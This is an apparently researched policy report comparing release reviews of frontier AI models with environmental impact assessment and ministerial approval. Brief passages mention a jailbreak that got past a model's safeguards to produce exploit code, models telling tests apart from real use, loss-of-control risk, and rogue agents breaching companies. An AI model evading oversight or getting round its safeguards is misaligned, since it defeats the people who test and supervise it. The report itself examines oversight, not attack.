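# Independent review bodies for frontier AI releases

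## What a release review body does, and how environmental approval works

A release review body examines a highly capable AI model before people outside the company that built it can use it. The body then advises on the release, decides whether it may go ahead, or certifies that the company has managed the risks. Some governments already test models before public release, and in the United States politicians have in practice decided when some models came out. This raises the problem of how to stop politicians' wishes from shaping a technical finding about danger. Environmental regulators have faced this problem for decades, because governments that rule on mines, dams and highways often want them built.

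### Frontier models and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually rely on the computing power used for training, the developer's size, or both. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the state's frontier AI law, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. California puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, appears to use the same compute threshold (the draft prints it as "10✖26"), but it sorts developers into tiers by their spending on AI as well as by revenue. Each higher tier carries all the duties of the tiers below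 it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

Release means making a model available to people outside the developer. Both texts use the word "deploy" for this and exclude cases where an outsider receives the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a developer can give a model to a government tester without releasing it. The definition also excludes internal use, meaning the developer's own use of a model it has not released. However, California requires its large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments they make of internal use.

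Release is often a process rather than a single event. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The main difference between them for a review body is how much control the developer keeps.

Under staged access, a developer gives selected partners access to a model first and expands access later. The US developer Anthropic did this in 2026 with its model Mythos. According to Lawfare, the company gave Mythos to a chosen group of private organizations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government, so that they could take precautions before any wider release.

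General availability opens the model to anyone, but it stays on servers that the developer or its partners run. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that a developer can update or shut down a hosted model with little disruption if problems appear. The developer can also watch for misuse and cut off users.

With open weights, the developer publishes the numerical parameters of the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and retrain it. Solaiman notes that developers then have difficulty tracking misuse and that users can more easily disable the safety controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the resulting spread of risk irreversible. Releasing a model in stages offers limited protection if security fails. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as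 a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights among the changes to a model that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

Proposals for review before release are meant to prevent three harms that would be hard to reverse. These are cyberattacks carried out with AI help, biological weapons developed with AI help, and loss of control, in which a model evades the people meant to supervise it. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological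 weapons. Lawfare cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing unit, that Mythos could, with some reliability, manage a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. Bengio and colleagues also found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests may miss dangerous abilities, and a clean result is weaker evidence than it once was.

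### Testing, advising, deciding and enforcing

The word "review" covers four jobs: testing, advising, deciding and enforcing. Suppose a tester finds that a new model can break into poorly defended company networks. An adviser reads the result and recommends that only security teams get the model for the first three months. A decision-maker then accepts the recommendation, rejects it, or refuses the release outright. If the decision-maker accepts the recommendation but the developer opens the model to everyone after one month, an enforcer has to notice and order the developer to stop.

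A single body may do all four jobs, or only one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute argues that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace. Even with enough staff, CAISI would control only its evaluation findings and part of the timetable, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

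The FRONTIER Act would divide the work differently, by licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors who judge whether a very large developer manages catastrophic risk adequately. They would examine the developer's procedures, monitoring and safeguards as much as any one model. Australian environmental law also divides the work. The minister decides on project approvals but may delegate that power, while the head of the new National Environmental Protection Agency (National EPA) handles compliance and enforcement (Trainor, Duane and colleagues, 2026, *EPBC Act reforms and national EPA commencing soon*). The agency opened on 1 July 2026 with some of its powers still to come (Dellios, Wood and colleagues, 2026, *NEPA is here*).

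### Ministerial direction and independence

"Minister" here means the political head who could direct the body. In the United States, that is the president or a cabinet secretary. Ministerial direction is an instruction from that person about what the body should decide or how it should work.

Formal direction of a regulator rests on a legal power. In the environmental permitting rules for England and Wales, the part headed *Powers and functions of the regulator and the appropriate authority* lets that authority give a regulator general or specific directions, including a direction not to use a particular power. The rules are public, so anyone can see who may give these directions.

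A government can direct a regulator informally, without a statute, through a phone call, a remark to a newspaper or a hint about next year's budget. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries, most of them in energy, communications, transport and water, and asked how governments made their preferences about decisions known. Thirty named public consultations, five named statements in the media and four named informal contact. The OECD considers informal contact potentially the strongest form of pressure, because it escapes public scrutiny. Four may well be too low, since the regulators were reporting on themselves and had little reason to disclose awkward conversations. Regulators can answer public pressure more easily. In 2011 France's energy minister announced that households would get smart meters at no cost. That decision belonged to the energy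 regulator, whose chairman said publicly that the minister had no authority over it.

Some laws are meant to rule out both kinds. Section 7 of the Housing (Scotland) Act 2010, *Independence from Ministers*, forbids ministers to give the housing regulator directions about its functions or to "otherwise seek to control" how it performs them, unless other legislation allows it.

A clause of this sort creates formal independence, the independence guaranteed by statute. Actual independence is how freely the body makes its day-to-day decisions. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, measure the two separately. Their formal indicators include the length of the chief's term, the rules on dismissal, the source of the budget, and the conditions for overturning a decision. For actual independence from politicians, they consider factors such as how often staff move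 between politics and the agency, how partisan the appointments are, and how much politicians influence the budget.

Across 16 European regulators, formal independence had a weak positive relationship with actual independence that was not statistically significant, and it accounted for about 5 percent of the variation. Germany's financial regulator was freer than its statute suggested, while the Dutch telecommunications regulator had strong guarantees but little freedom in practice. Sixteen cases are too few to show that statutes make no difference, but they do show that an agency with a good statute can still be compliant. The result also depends on how actual independence is measured, because it has to be inferred from signs of it. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) inferred it from data on who became chief executive.

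### An environmental impact assessment, step by step

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a procedure for studying, reviewing and publishing a project's likely environmental effects before anyone decides on the project. National laws vary, but *COP 8 Decision VIII/28*, a set of voluntary guidelines adopted by the member states of the Convention on Biological Diversity, describes the usual sequence from screening to monitoring. Some countries, including Australia, add a referral step before screening.

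In a hypothetical case, a company wants to dig a copper mine uphill from a wetland that feeds migrating birds and supplies a town with water.

The procedure begins with a referral, in which the company, known as the proponent, notifies the authority of its plans. The company could describe the mine as two small ones, each too minor to attract attention. A friendly official could also privately tell the company that it doesn't need to file.

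At screening, officials decide whether the project needs a full study, a limited one or none. They may use lists of project types, maps of sensitive places, expert judgment or a mix of these. The guidelines give wetlands as an example of areas where some assessment should always take place, so a country that follows them would assess this mine. A minister has less room to exempt a favored project when the map is fixed in advance than when each case is judged separately. Politics still affects the earlier work of drawing the map and setting the thresholds, which the guidelines describe as partly technical and partly political.

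During scoping, the authority, with input from the public, writes terms of reference that list the impacts the study must examine and the alternatives it must compare, including another site or no mine at all. Interference at this stage is hard to spot later. If a minister's office has groundwater removed from the list, the company can answer every question without mentioning the town's wells. The guidelines therefore tie the quality of the later review to the quality of these terms.

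The company then prepares its impact statement, often through consultants. The statement contains a technical report, a plan for managing the damage and a summary for general readers. It should describe the wetland as it is now, the changes the mine is predicted to cause and how certain those predictions are. Under the guidelines, surveys should run long enough to cover the seasons. In this case, a survey made only in winter could miss the birds entirely. The main pressure at this stage comes from the company, which pays the consultants and wants the permit.

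Once the authority has published the statement, the public can comment on it. Residents, scientists and local groups can point out errors or add what they know about the wetland. But an authority in a hurry could allow only two weeks for a thousand pages, and the company could withhold annexes as confidential. According to the guidelines, distance, language and poverty also keep people from taking part, even when nobody intends it.

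In the independent review, specialists check whether the statement is accurate and gives the decision-maker enough information to decide. Under the guidelines, reviewers should be independent, as far as possible, of whoever prepared the statement. This protects the review from the company's influence, but does not by itself stop a minister from choosing agreeable reviewers or asking them to soften a paragraph before publication.

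An agency or the minister then decides whether to approve the mine. The guidelines call this decision "essentially a political choice" and recommend that the proponent and the decision-maker be separate entities, which matters where the state owns the mine. A minister who reads that the wetland will probably dry out, and approves the mine for the sake of jobs, has not interfered with the assessment, and voters can see both the prediction and the choice. If the minister had the prediction removed from the review, voters would think the mine was safe. A company that is refused approval may redesign the project and apply again.

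An approval normally carries conditions. The decision-maker might limit how much water the mine draws in dry months and require a lined pond for its waste. Lobbying at this stage tends to be about wording, since an inspector can check water use against a limit in liters but can hardly check a promise to minimize it.

Monitoring starts with construction and continues through the life of the mine. The company measures water levels and bird numbers, and the regulator compares the measurements with the predictions and checks that the company is keeping to the conditions of the approval. A government that dislikes the results can weaken this oversight without changing the approval, by cutting the inspection budget or letting the regulator know that prosecutions are unwelcome.

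The table compares a frontier model with the mine. Its last column describes a full review that a government might design, regardless of what current law provides.

| Step | Mine near a wetland | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Company notifies the authority of its plans | Developer notifies the review body of a planned release |
| Screening | Officials check project type and location | Body checks training compute, developer size or early signs of dangerous capability |
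| Scoping | Authority lists the impacts and alternatives to study | Body lists the risks to test and the access testers need |
| Impact statement | Company predicts effects and proposes protections | Developer reports its test results and safeguards |
| Public comment | Residents and scientists respond | Outside researchers and the public respond to a published version |
| Independent review | Specialists check the statement | Outside testers check the developer's evidence and run their own tests |
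| Decision | Agency or minister approves or refuses the mine | Review body or minister allows, delays or refuses the release |
| Conditions | Decision-maker limits water use and waste | Decision-maker requires staged access or safeguards, or bars release of the weights |
| Monitoring | Regulator inspects the site and compares results with predictions | Body receives incident reports, retests the model and checks the safeguards |

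## How governments review frontier model releases today

At the start of 2026, the US federal government tested frontier models by agreement with their developers and had no public procedure for withholding one from release. CAISI did most of this testing and could report on a model but not restrict it. Anthropic had worked with federal testers for nearly two years, and in early May Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give CAISI early access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). By the end of June, Anthropic and OpenAI had both limited their newest models under federal pressure.

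### Executive Order 14409

The change began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities, and the White House started work on an executive order. President Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) linked the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The order he signed on 2 June was milder. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its developer shares it with other partners, down from 90 in the May draft, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

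*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is published in full in the Federal Register. Section 3 gave several agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

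The 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to those other partners. News reports often describe it as a review before public release, but the public may wait longer. Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum and no consequence for a bad test result. It provides for testing and for choosing partners but does not say who would decide on the release.

Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for releasing AI models. This only stops officials from basing a licensing scheme on section 3. A developer could not sue the government for doing so, because nobody has a right under section 5 to enforce the order in court. Section 5 also preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

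### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in the weeks before launch US and British government testers, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards.

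At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. As the Atlantic Council points out, these controls normally target a defined end use, such as building a weapon, but the department named no prohibited use.

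A report from Amazon had prompted this. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic repeated the work on other models. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including its own lightweight Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its findings, but the government disclosed no specific threat that outsiders could weigh against them.

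One official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a better classifier can close a jailbreak but does not secure a poorly defended federal network.

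Anthropic eventually addressed the problem by training a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flags harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

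Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the shutdown. Without a published CAISI finding, outsiders can't tell whether the testers reached that view after the directive or officials already knew of it and issued the directive anyway.

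The terms of the settlement are also unclear. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic published its own list, which included earlier government access to models and safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. The Atlantic Council notes that the two sides negotiated in private, while the Commerce Department explains many of its other restrictions publicly in the Federal Register. Other developers therefore cannot know which commitments the government required for Fable's return and which Anthropic volunteered.

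Anthropic and the government were in a dispute before the June directive. In March, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This does not prove that the directive was retaliation. But the administration was fighting Anthropic in court while deciding whether its product could stay on the market, and a published technical finding would have been the best evidence that the two matters were separate.

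### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable was still offline, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios reported the request on 25 June in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) and called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. About 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

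OpenAI's own account differs slightly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it had told the government about its partners' participation, but did not mention any approval. OpenAI judged that Sol, the most powerful of the model's three versions, was below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber danger. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI accepted the limits as the best route to a broad release within weeks, but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

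CAISI then did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced that night that the public would get GPT-5.6 on 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's account, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope rest entirely with the companies (*Scoop*, 2026). On launch day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with senior officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not say what the changes were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, 2026).

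CAISI ran the tests, but White House staff made the request, and OpenAI was also negotiating with cabinet members. A law forbidding cabinet members to direct CAISI would have changed little, because officials could still have told OpenAI directly what they wanted.

The executive order's framework was meant to formalize such dealings. An official said on 3 August that it was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, noted that the framework came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The White House had still not made it public by 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what the public did not know, including which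 models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter a great deal to Britain, whose testers had examined Fable before its launch.

### Is this licensing?

Critics on the left and the right say that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner, one of its vice presidents. Conner argues that the administration's steps together created a license, though no single step did, because the administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. On this view, OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, since the company had just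 watched the government force Anthropic's models off the market.

Conner also describes how a president could abuse this control. An administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner does not claim that either has happened, but the framework's secrecy means the public might not find out if one did.

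*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, made the more practical complaint on 26 June that nobody knew the requirements, including the administration. Companies that do not know the standard cannot prepare for it or show that officials have treated them worse than a competitor. The paper's author had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would turn into compulsory preapproval.

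Some critics object to how the government vets models, and others to government vetting itself. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the Fable directive arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the model. The free-market James Madison Institute worries that an administration able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions, which might concern safety at first and later what a model is allowed to say. An article from the conservative think tank AEI argues that licensing would slow innovation and protect established firms from new competitors, and prefers standards that develop from industry practice.

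The administration's first defense is that, under the order, testing is voluntary and companies choose their own release dates. Its stronger argument is about security. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. If a jailbreak gave the public those abilities through Fable, attackers could use them before hospitals, banks and utilities had repaired their systems. A few weeks' delay gives defenders a head start, and the government may have intelligence about attackers that a developer lacks. Even Conner grants that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

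Defenders of the process can also point to its speed. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to general release in 13 days, and Fable returned after 19 days. A bill drafted in response to Mythos could hardly have become law in that time. Altman told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The summer's process was reasonably quick, but without a published standard, outsiders could not easily judge whether it was fair, and even the companies seem to have worked out the rules as they went.

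The White House is right that this is not legally a license. No federal statute required OpenAI to wait for permission, and it could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But the Fable directive had shown that the government could cut off a flagship product in an evening if its developer turned down an informal request, so even a polite request to OpenAI then carried much of the force of an order. The critics' description therefore fits June and July well, although two models in a single summer are weak evidence of a lasting system. The companies had to wait for officials, which is the main burden of licensing, without the usual protections, such as known criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal.

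Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a more predictable process. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute, and OpenAI wants a repeatable one. The Atlantic Council would have CAISI conduct the safety reviews and let the Commerce Department's export-control bureau restrict a model only if CAISI issues a written finding. It also warns that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director, and that developers may share less with testers if their disclosures can be used to shut them down.

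### The White House Accord

The administration moved toward self-regulation on 29 September, when Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI). Each company promised four layers of control, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack or gain unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor then assesses the monitoring, and an independent board committee oversees both the team and the auditor.

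The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. None of the four layers gives a government body a say in whether a model is released. The auditor might well catch a weakness that CAISI would miss in a short test, but would report it to the board of the company that wants to release the model.

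On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Its members include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

Members of the task force met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December to set deadlines. According to the White House statement, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance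 by the same date. None of these deadlines had passed in early December, so compliance could not yet be judged.

The June order remained in place alongside the Accord, so the administration had a secret framework for testing models before release and a public pledge under which companies mostly check themselves. It has not yet explained how the two fit together when a company's auditor is satisfied and the NSA is not.

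### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the July bill that would license IVOs and allow emergency orders against dangerous models, has not become law. It began as a bipartisan effort by Representatives Lori Trahan (D-MA) and Jay Obernolte (R-CA). Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override state AI laws only where they are weaker. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won both chambers in November, which probably improves a stricter bill's chances, but the current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors must then reintroduce any bill it has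 not passed.

A second bill, the American AI Security Act, would come closer to a true license. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

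Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The clearances are an advantage, since an outside firm may not know which weaknesses hostile states are looking for. But the bill would give the NSA far more power over a release than CAISI has now, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was in court with Anthropic over the supply-chain designation.

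### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to block a release. It tests models that developers agree to share. In its 2023 paper introducing the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, the government said it was not a regulator. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to the department's secretary of state. A minister who wanted to stop a model could ask the institute for evidence but would need legal power from elsewhere.

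The European Union relies on a statute, the AI Act of 2024. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties, but the developer does not need its approval before release. After release, the Commission can request under Article 93 that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They give the EU a published legal basis for pulling a model from the market, which the United States lacked in June. As in the United States, however, the reviewers work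 for politicians, since the AI Office is a department of the Commission and answers to the commissioners who lead it.

China comes closest to requiring permission. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees the process and publishes lists of the services that have completed it. Although this is a filing rather than a license, the James Madison Institute, an opponent of the system, describes the result as a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. The measures do include political content rules, among them a duty to uphold "core socialist values".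 The review's chain of command is also openly political, since the Cyberspace Administration doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission headed by Xi Jinping.

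## Who makes the final decision: the body or the minister

The American, British, European and Chinese reviewers of frontier models all answer to politicians. Environmental and planning laws use a wider range of arrangements: a minister decides after a body gives advice, a minister delegates the decision to an agency, or an independent panel makes the final decision. Britain gave a commission the final say on major projects but soon returned that power to ministers.

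### Public advice, political decision

Under Western Australia's Environmental Protection Act 1986, the environment minister, rather than the state's Environmental Protection Authority, decides whether a major proposal goes ahead. The Authority assesses the proposal and sends the minister a report recommending whether it should go ahead and on what conditions. The minister publishes the report and consults other ministers with a stake in the project before deciding.

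The authority and the minister sometimes disagree. In 2016 the authority advised against a uranium mine that the Canadian company Cameco wanted to build at Yeelirrie, because the mine could wipe out several species of tiny groundwater animals that live nowhere else. Albert Jacob, the environment minister, approved it in January 2017, citing wider economic and social benefits. Conservationists challenged the approval in court and lost, because the law let the minister weigh other considerations against the authority's advice. But nobody had altered the authority's finding, and anyone in the state could read that the experts feared extinctions and that the minister had approved the mine anyway.

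The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment has a narrower job. For large or complex projects, Dutch authorities must ask it to review the environmental impact report. The commission assembles a group of specialists for each case and publishes their advice on whether the report contains the information the decision-maker needs. It does not recommend for or against the project, so politicians have little reason to accuse it of taking sides. However, a minister can present a favorable review as an endorsement of the project, even though the commission has only confirmed that the report describes the damage properly.

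### Delegation and Australia's National EPA

Australia's government changed its mind several times about what the National EPA should do. Graeme Samuel reviewed the national environmental law in 2020. *Federal environmental reform*, a guide to the changes by the law firm Allens, says he recommended an enforcement office inside the environment department and a separate commissioner to report on how well governments applied new national standards. He did not propose an agency that would approve projects.

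The government's later Nature Positive Plan went much further, proposing a separate agency that would decide on projects and a "call-in power" for the minister to take over selected applications. In 2024 the government limited the agency's role to enforcement and left approvals with the minister. Even this version met opposition in the Senate, and the government had shelved the bill by February 2025. Many observers attribute the retreat to tensions with Western Australia's government before the federal election.

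The laws that finally created the agency in late 2025 split decisions between the minister and the agency's chief executive. National EPA says that some of its decisions are delegated by the minister and others belong to its chief executive. The chief executive has powers under nine environmental laws, including powers over permits for dumping at sea and exporting hazardous waste, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Environment Protection Reform Bill 2025*. Approvals for mines, dams and other major projects stayed with the minister, as the environment department had announced in *Introduction of Environment Protection Reform Bill 2025*.

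Section 515AAA, set out in the *Environment Protection Reform Act 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), allows the minister to delegate most powers, including these approvals, to the chief executive or senior staff by signing an instrument. In July 2026 Dellios and colleagues expected the agency to eventually make most decisions on whether projects need approval and whether they get it, though they did not know when this would start.

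Under subsection (5), anyone using a delegated power is "subject to the directions of the delegator". HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, also describes the agency's delegated approvals as subject to ministerial direction. The subsection does not limit directions to general policy, so it appears to cover an instruction about a single mine. The minister can therefore direct the chief executive when they are approving a mine, but not when they are refusing a sea-dumping permit. Section 515AC requires the minister to keep a public register of delegations, but not to list directions in it.

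Under Australia's Acts Interpretation Act, a person who delegates a power can still use it personally. The minister can therefore decide a case before the agency does, even though section 515AAA does not mention taking a decision back from the agency. Once the agency has decided, its decision legally counts as the minister's own, and the minister needs a specific power to reopen it.

The environmental law lets the minister reconsider screening decisions made by officials. In June 2020, an official in the environment department ruled that an extension of the Ensham coal mine needed approval under the national law. Almost three years later, Plibersek, as environment minister, personally reconsidered the ruling and confirmed it, as she recorded in *Statement of reasons for reconsideration decision* (2023). She could have reversed it, so a delegated decision can remain open to the minister long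 after an official has made it.

### Independent panels

In New South Wales, the Independent Planning Commission decides the most disputed major developments instead of the minister. The state set up the commission in 2018 to handle projects that attract at least 50 public objections, that the local council opposes, or whose applicant has made political donations. The planning department assesses the project and recommends an outcome. A panel of commissioners then hears from the public, makes the decision and publishes its reasons.

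In 2019 the commission refused a large coal mine in the Bylong Valley that the department had considered fit for approval. The courts upheld the refusal. Mining companies complained about the commission, and the state government ordered a review of whether to keep it. The reviewer recommended keeping it, and the government agreed, but other commissioners could see that an unwelcome decision might put the whole institution at risk.

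New Zealand's Fast-track Approvals Bill of March 2024 would have let three ministers make the final decision on large projects after hearing from an expert panel, whose advice they could reject. Parliament received about 27,000 submissions on the bill. Critics objected to the concentration of power, and the auditor-general warned about conflicts of interest and a lack of transparency. In August, Infrastructure Minister Chris Bishop announced that the panels would decide instead, and Parliament passed the bill in that form in December.

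Critics of the original bill won the argument about who should decide, but the government still largely controlled which projects reached the panels and how the panels judged them. Parliament listed 149 projects that could enter the fast track, and the infrastructure minister can refer others. The Act also favors approval, because a panel can generally refuse a project on its merits only if the harm is out of proportion to the regional or national benefits.

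In AI, the comparable power is deciding which models need review. The June executive order gives that power to the director of the NSA. If a minister held it, an independent panel could decide freely on the models it reviewed and still never see the one that worried its members most.

### The commission that Britain abolished

Britain's Planning Act 2008 created the Infrastructure Planning Commission to decide on power stations, airports and other nationally significant projects. Earlier procedures had been slow, and the public inquiry into Heathrow's fifth terminal had lasted almost four years. Ministers would write national policy statements on what the country needed, Parliament would scrutinize them, and the commission would apply them to each project. Where no statement was in force, the commission could only make a recommendation.

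The coalition government that took office in 2010 argued that ministers who answer to Parliament should make such decisions. It abolished the commission on 1 April 2012, less than six months after the commission granted its first consent, for a waste-burning power plant in Bedfordshire. The commission's work moved to the Planning Inspectorate, which examines each application and sends a recommendation to the responsible minister. The government kept strict time limits, so it evidently believed that decisions could be quick without an independent body making them.

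The commission had almost no record to criticize. Ministers objected on principle to unelected commissioners making the decisions, so good performance would probably not have saved it. A body that decides on frontier models could face the same objection, particularly if only one party had supported its creation. Still, to abolish the commission, the government had to announce its plan and get a law through Parliament, which took nearly two years, whereas a minister can privately instruct a delegate in an afternoon.

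### Overrides in the national interest

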